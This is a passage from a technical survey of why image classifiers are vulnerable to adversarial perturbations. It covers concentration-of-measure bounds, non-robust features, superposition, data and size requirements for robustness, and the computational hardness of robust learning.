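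The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality. The oldest such inequality is that, among all plane shapes of a given area, a disc has the shortest perimeter. On a sphere, among all sets of mistakes of a given size, a round cap is furthest on average from the other points. But in 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins only about 2.33/√500, or 0.10, above the equator, and nearly all points lie close to the equator. Most points are therefore close to a mistake even when the mistakes are arranged to be as far away as possible on average.

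In their main experiment, Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points from the spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new random points. But their attack found mistakes on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. By the formula, the average distance would be below about 0.23 even if the network misclassified only one point in ten million. They also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the mistakes were about as far away as the theorem allows.

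The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose units square their inputs, on unlimited data, it learned a perfect solution. With a million training points, the same kind of network made no errors in random tests but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that should separate the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data.

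*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument from spheres to any distribution of data. If a classifier has ordinary error α, the inputs it misclassifies form a set with probability α. Its robust error is the probability that an input lies within distance ε of that set. This is at least h(α, ε), the smallest probability that an input lies within ε of a set, taken over all sets with probability at least α. If h is close to 1 for small α and ε, a classifier that makes even a few mistakes cannot be robust.

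Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption, that some function generates the images from d independent, normally distributed numbers. One can think of these as describing lighting, pose and similar features. The function must be smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving the d numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. For any classifier that assigns no more than half of the images to one class, the share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of length η or less is at least

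1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this share is 83%. If L = 1 and the images are scaled to an average length of about √d, such a perturbation is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that if two classifiers agree on nearly all images, a single small perturbation will usually change both answers, which is consistent with the transfer between networks that Szegedy and colleagues observed. But Fawzi and colleagues' theorem counts every change of label, including correct ones, so it has the same flaw as the hemisphere example.

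In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) consider images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. They assume that the images in a class have a probability density of at most U, where U = 1 means that they are spread evenly over the whole cube. Pick a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from it is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

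1 − U · e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. In an image of 150,528 numbers, a perturbation of length 1 changes each number by about 0.0026, which is less than the smallest difference the image file can store.

The guarantee is much weaker for the maximum norm, which most RobustBench tests use. At a budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even with U = 1, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets behave almost as their formula predicts, so a better proof would not help much. They obtain a stronger result for classes to which the classifier assigns only a small part of the cube.

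### Networks that pass random tests

Concentration of measure also explains why random testing misses these failures. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, including the one that leads to the nearest mistake. Suppose a photograph with 150,528 numbers lies at distance 1 from a flat decision boundary, so that a perturbation of length 1 in the right direction reaches it. Random noise of length 100 typically moves the photograph only about 100/√150,528, or 0.26, toward or away from the boundary, and pushes it across about once in 19,000 attempts. A test with 1,000 noisy copies would probably find no mistakes.

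Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, build a mathematical model with this behaviour. According to the survey, the model assumes a condition on how the data are distributed and covers both linear and curved boundaries. With high probability, random perturbations do little, but small harmful ones exist and an attacker can find them from the gradient. A perturbation that works on one input is also very likely to work on others from its class. They call such a classifier "probabilistically stable", although it is unstable in the worst case. They find that even a small margin between the data and the boundary can hide the weakness from random tests. Such tests are useful for predicting the effect of a noisy camera, but they don't show that a classifier is safe from an attacker.

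Errors under random noise, however, do imply that there are mistakes nearby. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) derives this from an isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions. Suppose that independent normal noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel of a photograph, and that a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. Then at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of a mistake, although the noise in each has a length of about 388σ. If the network misclassifies one copy in a million, the distance is still only 4.75σ. This result needs no assumption about natural images, because the tester chooses the distribution of the noise. But it applies to the noisy copies, and does not by itself show that there is a mistake near the clean photograph.

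### Do natural images meet the assumptions?

A random point in the cube of all possible images looks like static on an old television. Photographs fill a tiny part of that cube, so U is enormous for any real class. Suppose every pixel in a class is limited to half of its range and the images are spread evenly within those limits. Then U is 2^150,528, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129, an average change per pixel of a third of the full range. Real photographs are far more restricted, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

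Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the number of dimensions is not the main cause. They imagine enlarging the handwritten digits of MNIST by replacing every pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by b², but the best possible robustness, relative to the length of the image vectors, stays the same. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which consist of almost as many numbers. The classifier for photographs was much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, which they attribute at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs.

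Human vision is another reason for doubt. The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues applies to any classifier, including a person. If people keep the same answer under all small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth function of very many independent numbers. Fawzi and colleagues present this conclusion as a constraint on realistic models of images.

Measured robustness also falls well short of the theoretical limits. Fawzi and colleagues fitted an image generator with d = 100 to CIFAR-10 and calculated that, for any classifier, a quarter of the images must have a harmful perturbation no longer than 10% of the image's length. The corresponding figure was about 0.02% for the ordinary networks they tested and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. For data modelled by that generator, the limit would allow a network 50 times as robust as the best they tested.

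Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They described a set that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit, while an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had mistakes at an average distance of 1.3. The larger distance is possible because MNIST digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary much more in some directions than in others, and mistakes at the far end of one of these directions are a long way from most digits. No classifier is known to make mistakes only there, but the example shows that a 1% error rate alone does not force mistakes to be close to most digits.

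*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a general method for estimating h from a sample of real images. A program searches for a set that contains at least a share α of the sample but has as few other images as possible within distance ε of it. The program considers only sets with simple shapes, such as unions of balls. The estimate approaches the true value as the sample and the complexity of the shapes grow together, provided the search finds the best set. In most of the paper's tests, the estimated limit on robustness was much higher than the robustness of the best networks.

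Their search could miss the best set, so the true limit might have been higher. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched half-spaces instead, which are the regions on one side of a flat boundary. For CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget, this raised the estimate of achievable robust accuracy from about 82% to above 93%. Concentration could therefore account for at most about 7 percentage points of robust error, while the best network on RobustBench has a robust error of 26%.

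These estimates use only the images and ignore their labels, so randomly shuffling the labels wouldn't change them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that finding the true limit requires labels, and that the limit could be lower than 93%. Prescott and colleagues don't claim that a learning algorithm could find a classifier that reaches their figure. Their result removes one proposed obstacle to robustness, but others may remain.

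The way networks learn from images is a more likely cause of fragility if the images don't make it inevitable. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, describe data that lie on a low-dimensional surface within a high-dimensional space, as photographs may do. A network can learn the right labels on the surface and still be wrong just beside it, and many directions lead off the surface. A good classifier can still be robust on such data. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021), the best possible classifier for a model of handwritten zeros and sixes became harder to fool as the dimension of the surface fell. On one test digit, the attack needed a perturbation of length 7 when the surface had 100 dimensions, 11 when it had 10 and 22.6 when it had one.

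The enlarged digits also suggest that training is at fault. Enlarging them leaves the best possible robustness unchanged, yet Shafahi and colleagues found that classifiers trained in the ordinary way were much easier to fool on the larger images. The networks may have relied on patterns that predict well but are easily disrupted, or they may have been too small or had too few examples to learn anything more robust.

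## Do networks rely on patterns that predict well but break easily?

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not a person could see it. Some of these patterns may be real but so faint that a small perturbation reverses them, and a network that uses them will be accurate but fragile. Experiments on photographs show that such patterns exist and that networks use them, although some adversarial examples have other causes.

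### One reliable clue and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input number, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

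With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak number matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses only x₁, which is right 95% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 2η, or 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak number moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The attack can't change the sign of x₁, so the less accurate classifier is still right 95% of the time.

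A cleverer way of combining the clues doesn't remove the conflict. Let e be a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs where x₁ matches the label, and e′ its error rate where x₁ does not. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

pe + (1 − p)e′ ≤ δ.

The attack gives the weak numbers exactly the distribution they have under the opposite label. An attacked input whose x₁ matches its label therefore looks just like an unaltered input with the opposite label and a misleading x₁. The classifier gets the first right only when it would get the second wrong, which happens at rate e′. In the same way, it gets attacked inputs with a misleading x₁ right at rate e. Its accuracy under attack is

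pe′ + (1 − p)e ≤ (p/(1 − p)) · (pe + (1 − p)e′) ≤ pδ/(1 − p),

where the first inequality holds because p is at least 1/2. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

More data would not help, because the conflict comes from the distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for a slightly larger η, a standard method of training linear classifiers gives a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only x₁.

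In this model, an attacked input resembles the opposite class in nearly all its numbers. The classifier's answer counts as wrong only because the attack leaves the label unchanged. People decide the label of a photograph, so the model is relevant to photographs if they contain faint patterns that predict the label and that people don't notice. The model does not show that a classifier of photographs can't be both accurate and robust, and Tsipras and colleagues accept that such a classifier may exist.

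Their networks did show the same trade-off as those on RobustBench. Adversarial training at the 8/255 budget lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 79.6%. With few training examples, adversarial training could instead raise clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. According to its fitted curve for one attack, the perturbations that fool a network with 80% accuracy are about a third as large as those that fool a network with 60%.

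Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 5 and 7 apart. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. When they restricted ordinary training to the few most strongly correlated pixels, the classifier became more robust than the adversarially trained one.

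### Learning from images with wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for faint but predictive patterns in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that maps an image x to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker changes every image, within the allowed limit, to lower it as much as possible. In the example above, the attack lowers the average for x₁ from 0.90 to 0.84, so x₁ is robust. It lowers the average for each weak number from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak numbers are useful but not robust.

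Their main experiment runs as follows.

1. Train an ordinary network on a set of photographs.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one. Under the rule, the target for every bird is "cat". (A random target is occasionally the true class.)
3. Perturb the photograph slightly until the network assigns it to the target class. For CIFAR-10 the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about two of the 255 brightness steps per colour value.
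4. Label the perturbed photograph with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.
5. Train a new network on this set only, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The second set of photographs, Restricted ImageNet, sorts animals into nine broad groups.

| Training set for the new network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
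|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned nothing from them about real cats. The fixed rule is the more demanding test because the visible features in the training set are all paired with wrong labels. A network that had learned the shape of a bird from those images would label birds as cats and score close to zero.

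Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the training data. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training photograph, altered a randomly chosen other photograph until the network's last internal layer responded to both in nearly the same way. They gave the altered picture the label of the photograph it now matched. Ordinary training on these pictures gave 85.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 21.9% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5. On the original photographs, robust accuracy was 0% with ordinary training and 70.9% with adversarial training. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, ordinary training again gave 0% robust accuracy. So changing the training data alone can make an ordinarily trained network partly robust.

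Fragile features would also explain why one perturbation often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled photographs. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those photographs.

### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

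Several researchers published objections together with replies from the original team. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that when the targets are random, the perturbations can add a faint trace of a robust feature, and a new network can learn a little from it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they designed the fixed rule to exclude this leakage, because under that rule the robust features point firmly to the wrong class. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh notes that the definition of such features also covers a robust, useful feature mixed with fragile noise. But an attack would reverse only the noise, so a network trained on the result would tie the useful part to the wrong label and do badly on the test, which did not happen.

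Eric Wallace suggests in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the second network merely learns what the first one had learned, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues partly agree. A network that links green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on that error will learn something true about frog pictures. But the second network can acquire only features that the first one used, and it would do badly on real photographs if those features didn't predict real labels. The experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't simply be copying the first one's weights.

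Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful feature. His attack pushes one network towards the target class while keeping ten other networks, trained for the same task, at the correct answer. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, it fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but caused a newly trained network to make the same mistake only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack caused the same mistake in a newly trained network 52.1% of the time.

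He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. After training on his examples, a new network gave the true label to 2.5% of unaltered test photographs and the label that the rule would assign to 75.9%. It had learned to recognise what the pictures visibly showed, but under the wrong names. A network trained on standard adversarial examples gave the true label to 23.7% and the rule's label to 40.4%, so the visible features still had more influence than the fragile ones. Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite for their own networks, which they trained with different perturbations. Which kind of feature has more influence evidently depends on the details of the experiment.

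Nakkiran also describes a dataset that, he argues, has no fragile features under any reasonable definition. Each image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight random noise in the pixels, and 10% of the training images have wrong labels. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 images, including those with wrong labels, changed its answer for nearly every test image after a perturbation of 0.01 per pixel. Fitting the wrong labels requires a function that changes very quickly. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data.

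Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Better training might remove the bugs, but rewarding a network only for accuracy would still encourage it to use fragile features.

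The relabelling result also matters for security. Nakkiran points out that an attacker could keep the correct labels and imperceptibly perturb every training photograph towards another class. By symmetry with the original experiment, a network trained on those photographs would misclassify about 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 test images in the way the attacker intended.

### Rules that hold only in the training set

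A pattern can also predict the label perfectly in the training data but have no connection to it elsewhere. In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) imagine a person learning the foreign word for "fire truck" from pictures. Every picture of a fire truck contains a small blue line and no other picture does, so the learner may conclude that the word means "blue line". She would pass any test with similarly marked pictures but fail if someone erased the line. Thesing and colleagues call such a rule a false structure: it gives the right label on every training example but differs from the true rule elsewhere.

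Thesing and colleagues reproduced this in a network that reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The true label depends only on x₁, whose range is divided into seven intervals with alternating labels. In some training sets, x₂ also revealed the label, since it was 0.0001 when the label was 1 and zero otherwise. Networks trained on either seven or 5,000 of these examples learned to rely on x₂, so changing it by 0.0001 reversed their answer. When x₂ did not reveal the label, 5,000 examples were too few to learn the true rule, but 10,000 were enough. The researchers also proved that some network with the same architecture is stable and accurate and has a training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so neither the network's size nor the loss prevented it from learning the true rule.

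The second experiment used 60 small images with a vertical or horizontal stripe. Every image with a vertical stripe was brighter by 0.01 throughout, and every image with a horizontal stripe was darker by 0.01, a difference too small to see. The trained network classified all of 1,000 similar images correctly, but got all of 1,000 wrong when the brightness differences were reversed. Total brightness explains most but not all of this behaviour, because a few classifications did not follow it when the differences were fainter.

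Thesing and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training generally leads image classifiers to false structures. They compare the conjecture to a postulate of physics, which experiments can support but mathematics alone can't prove. Their experiments give it limited support, because the researchers planted the clues and did not measure how often repeated training runs would end the same way. The relabelling experiment is better evidence about photographs, but the features involved also predict the labels of new images, so they are not false in the same sense. Bastounis and colleagues use a similar unstable feature to explain their theorem about networks of fixed architecture.

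### Training that misses a robust network

Gradient training can produce a fragile network even when nobody has planted a clue in the data and a robust network would fit it too. Gal Vardi, Spencer Frei and their colleagues proved this for two-layer ReLU networks on certain kinds of data.

A small example shows how a network could rely on such a pattern. Take 10,000 training points in 10,000 dimensions, where each point has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Half the points belong to class A and half to class B. Two ReLU units are enough to classify them all. One unit adds up the values in the A points' positions, the other does the same for the B points' positions, and the score is the first sum minus the second. But an attacker can reduce the score of any A point to zero with a perturbation whose Euclidean length is only 0.01, by lowering every A position by 0.0001 and raising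 every B position by the same amount.

A different network could have a separate unit for each training point, which responds only when the number in that point's position exceeds 1/2. No perturbation shorter than 0.71 changes its answers on those points. However, the sum of its squared weights is more than 100 times as large, even when both networks divide their weights between layers in the way that minimises this sum. Gradient training tends towards networks that separate the classes with small weights. This favours units shared by many points, and an attacker can shift the output of these units by making many small changes to the input.

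Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and at least one is also perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss leads to a fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds the robust one. But training can't be the whole explanation, because standard training on the altered photographs produced a partly robust network. As Engstrom and colleagues argue, this means that no component of standard training makes networks fragile on every data set. The theorems about gradient training are compatible with this, since they too depend on the kind of data.

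### More features than dimensions

Another explanation for this fragility is how a network stores features. Suppose a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its units' outputs. If the layer has 1,000 units, at most 1,000 directions can be perpendicular to one another. To represent more features than that, the layer must let some directions overlap. This is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which is called interference. Interference does little harm as long as only a few features are present at a time.

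An attacker can activate many features at once. If 100,000 features have random directions in a layer of 1,000 units, two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. Changing every feature except a target feature by 0.001, with the sign chosen to match its overlap with the target, would raise the target's reading by about 2.5, more than if the target were fully present at strength 1. The changed features can all be unrelated to the target class, whereas Ilyas and colleagues argue that the perturbation adds real evidence for that class.

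*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tests whether superposition causes adversarial examples, as Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. It concludes from experiments on toy models and the image classifier ResNet18 that superposition is at least one cause. The toy models are weaker evidence than the image classifier. When a simple model only has to reproduce its input features, removing superposition almost guarantees robustness, because a change to one feature can then affect only that feature's output. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) leaves open whether trained networks suppress interference through their nonlinear steps or make use of it.

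Superposition can easily explain Nakkiran's examples, because the overlaps could differ from one network to the next. The relabelling experiment is harder to explain this way, because a new network learned from the perturbations how to recognise real photographs. If the perturbations worked only through accidental overlaps, those overlaps would have to be similar in separately trained networks and also match real differences between the classes.

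## Does robustness take more data, larger networks or more computation?

A robust classifier can require more training examples, a larger network or more computing time than one that is accurate only on unaltered inputs. Mathematicians have proved this for each resource, but only for tasks they designed for the proof or under assumptions about the data that photographs may not meet. For photographs, the best evidence comes from adversarial training, where more data and larger networks have raised robust accuracy but required steeply increasing amounts of computation.

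### When one example is enough for accuracy

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a task with two classes of points, each a list of d numbers. Points of class A are normally distributed around a list θ, and points of class B around −θ. The learner has to estimate θ from n labelled examples.

Let d be 10,000, let every entry of θ be 1 or −1, and let the noise in each number have standard deviation 5. A learner with a single example from class A can use it as a template w and score a new point x by w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d. The score averages about 10,000 for class A and −10,000 for class B, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its sign gives the correct class more than 99.9% of the time. But the template is mostly noise. An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.25 can shift the score by 0.25(|w₁| + … + |w_d|),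 or about 10,200, which reduces accuracy to about 50%. If the learner averages ten examples, most of the noise in the template cancels, so the same attack shifts the score by only about 3,800 and accuracy stays above 99.9%.

The gap widens with the number of dimensions, d. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to d^(1/4), so one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy however large d is. The learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples for robust accuracy at a fixed budget ε. They prove that no method can do much better, because every learner given fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples has a robust error close to one half.

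In the proof, the attacker has the same examples as the learner and uses them to compute the best estimate of θ. With few examples, every entry of this estimate is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from each class A point and add it to each class B point. The two classes then look the same to anyone who knows only those examples. The perturbation doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it fools every learner, much as one perturbation often fools several image classifiers.

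A small change to the data removes the gap. In another task from the same paper, every number is exactly 1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust, but rounding every number to 1 or −1 first undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that does this needs only one example to be robust too. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of digits a network needed to become robust. It made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

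Those photographs gave the clearest sign of a shortage of data. An adversarially trained network learned to classify nearly all its training photographs correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. Its robustness carried over to new photographs much less well than its ordinary accuracy, which was about 87%. On a collection of over 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with more training pictures well before robust accuracy did. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench later reached 73.71% robust accuracy using 300 million synthetic images, though network designs and training methods had also improved.

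### The law of robustness

Fitting n data points usually takes about n adjustable constants. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly can take about nd. Suppose the labels contain noise of variance σ², so that even the best possible rule has an average squared error of σ². If a network with p constants has an average squared error of at most σ² − a on its training data, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order

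(a/σ) · √(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. By this rule, a network with 60,000 constants could fit the digits, but its Lipschitz constant would be √784, or 28, times as large as for one with 47 million.

The proof starts with a fixed function f with Lipschitz constant L, and labels of 1 and −1 chosen by coin flips. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which here means that f(x) lies within a few multiples of L/√d of its average for nearly every input x. So f can't often be close to both 1 and −1, and its probability of being close to one of them is at most about e^(−d/L²). The probability that f fits all n labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p constants of limited size and precision can represent only about e^p different functions. The probability that any of those with Lipschitz constant L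 fits the labels is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

This bound is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so one can build a smooth function by placing a separate bump around each training point, with the label as its height. This function has n(d + 1) constants, or 47.1 million for a dataset the size of MNIST. The small example in the discussion of gradient training, where a robust network had a separate unit for each point, works the same way.

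### What the law implies for images

Real networks have needed far fewer constants than 47 million. In experiments by Madry and colleagues that Bubeck and Sellke cite, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 constants and reached 95% at about 3 million. The networks probably needed fewer because digits don't vary in 784 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller "effective dimension" in place of d, and they have proved this for data on certain curved surfaces. Two estimates put the effective dimension of MNIST slightly above 10. With values between 15 and 150, the law requires about 1 to 10 million constants, which is much closer to the experiments.

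They call this comparison "highly speculative". The law concerns the Lipschitz constant and the error on training data, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images with perturbations limited in the maximum norm.

The same calculation for ImageNet depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke guess that it is a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 numbers in an image. With 14 million images, that gives 10 to 100 billion constants, while the robust ImageNet networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. They conclude that robust networks for ImageNet may not exist yet simply because current ones are too small. But one of the estimates they cite puts the effective dimension at about 40, which gives only 560 million constants. They add that data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions, so this estimate may be too low.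 Until someone settles the effective dimension, nobody can use the law to tell whether the network with a billion constants and 71.0% robust accuracy is large enough.

These estimates also set the theorem's constants to 1. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit but unoptimized constants. If the noise level is 0.02, even a perfect fit is only 0.02 below it, and this version then needs about 59 million examples to give any guarantee that holds with 95% probability. MNIST has about a thousandth as many. For real data sets, the law is therefore a guide to how the quantities scale, and the figure of 47 million is not a proven minimum.

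The law also depends on the assumption that the data contain noise, because without noise a small smooth function might fit the data perfectly. Even with noise, the law applies only to networks that fit the noise, so it does not apply if training stops before that point. This is consistent with Nakkiran's experiment on black and white images, where a network became fragile only once it had fitted the wrong labels.

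The law is much weaker if the inputs don't satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that holds for any distribution of bounded inputs, but for n examples in d dimensions it grows only like n^(1/d). With 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 3 in 10 dimensions and 1.01 in 784 dimensions, which is practically no restriction. Peter shows that the original rate still holds under a weaker concentration condition than isoperimetry, provided there are enough examples for the size of the network.

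Peter also describes recent work that qualifies the law. Von Berg and colleagues (2026) proved a counterpart for classifiers, in which the average distance from an input to the decision boundary is at most on the order of p/(n√d), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers available. To keep that distance from shrinking, p has to grow like n√d instead of nd. For MNIST, n√d is about 1.7 million. Bombari and colleagues (2023) found that size alone may not make a network robust. In their analysis, one simple type of network stays fragile however large it is, while another becomes robust at about nd constants.

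### Tasks that no fast algorithm can learn robustly

With unlimited computing time, a learner could list every candidate classifier, test each one on the training examples under every allowed perturbation, and keep the best. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) shows that if one of N candidates is robust for the task, the number of examples this method needs grows only like log N. Each bad candidate soon fails on some example, and relatively few examples make it unlikely that any bad candidate passes them all. With 2^10,000 candidates, log N is only about 6,900. By this argument, the learner in Schmidt and colleagues' task never needs more than about d examples, so the extra data that robustness requires is large but not astronomical, although the number of candidates to test is astronomical.

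For some tasks there may be no practical shortcut. Bubeck and colleagues construct one with three properties:

- a fast algorithm learns an accurate linear classifier from a moderate number of examples;
- the same holds for the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier, even against large perturbations;
- any algorithm of a certain broad type needs a number of steps exponential in d to learn a classifier that withstands even small perturbations.

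These algorithms use statistical queries. Each query returns the average of some function of the input and the label, with a small error, and the algorithms have no access to individual examples. Gradient descent fits this description because the gradient of the loss is an average over the examples. Most other common training methods fit it too.

Bubeck and colleagues build the task from normally distributed points and a few randomly chosen directions. The two classes are far apart along these hidden directions, so a classifier that uses them is robust. But the distributions along them share many moments, such as the mean and the variance, with a normal distribution. A query that isn't closely aligned with the hidden directions therefore gets nearly the same answer whatever those directions are. In high dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the hidden ones, so the algorithm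 has to try exponentially many.

The proof doesn't cover algorithms that compare individual examples, such as one that copies the label of the nearest training point, but Bubeck and colleagues believe their task is hard for those too. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs another task that is hard for every efficient algorithm if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The robust classifier for this second task withstands perturbations about as large as the examples themselves.

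Both tasks are designed to hide the robust pattern, much as a cipher hides a message. These constructions prove that computing time can be the obstacle even when examples are plentiful and a robust classifier exists. But they give little reason to think that it is the obstacle for image recognition, since people recognize photographs robustly and nothing suggests that the difference between a cat and a dog is hidden in this way.

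### Networks too small to be stable

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić's theorem about fixed architectures, whose journal version appeared in November 2025, also concerns network size. It shows that for a family of classification tasks, every accurate ReLU network of a given architecture is unstable, although a larger network is both accurate and stable. Unlike the law of robustness, the theorem doesn't require noisy labels or many dimensions.

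All their tasks have the same striped design. In the simplest version, the inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a square. Vertical lines at x₁ = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on divide the square into stripes that narrow towards the left edge. The labels alternate between 0 and 1 from one stripe to the next, so the true label depends only on x₁. The data also contain a clue in x₂, which is δ for every example with label 1 and 0 for every example with label 0, where δ can be as small as one likes. This resembles the faint clue that Thesing and colleagues planted in their training data.

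1. Every architecture contains a network that classifies all the examples correctly. It computes x₂/δ, which is 1 or 0, and passes the result on to the output.
2. An attacker subtracts δ from x₂ in the examples with label 1. All the examples now lie on the line x₂ = 0, and their true labels haven't changed.
3. Along a line, each ReLU unit in the first layer switches on or off at most once. A layer of N₁ units therefore divides the line into at most N₁ + 1 pieces, and a next layer of N₂ units divides each of those into at most N₂ + 1. On every final piece, the network's output is a straight line.
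4. A straight line crosses the threshold between the two labels at most once. If three successive examples on a piece have alternating labels, the network gets at least one of them wrong.
5. If the network was accurate on the original data, its errors must be at examples that the attacker moved, so the tiny change to x₂ has fooled it.
6. A larger network with about two units for each stripe can ignore x₂ and read the label from x₁. Removing the clue has no effect on it.

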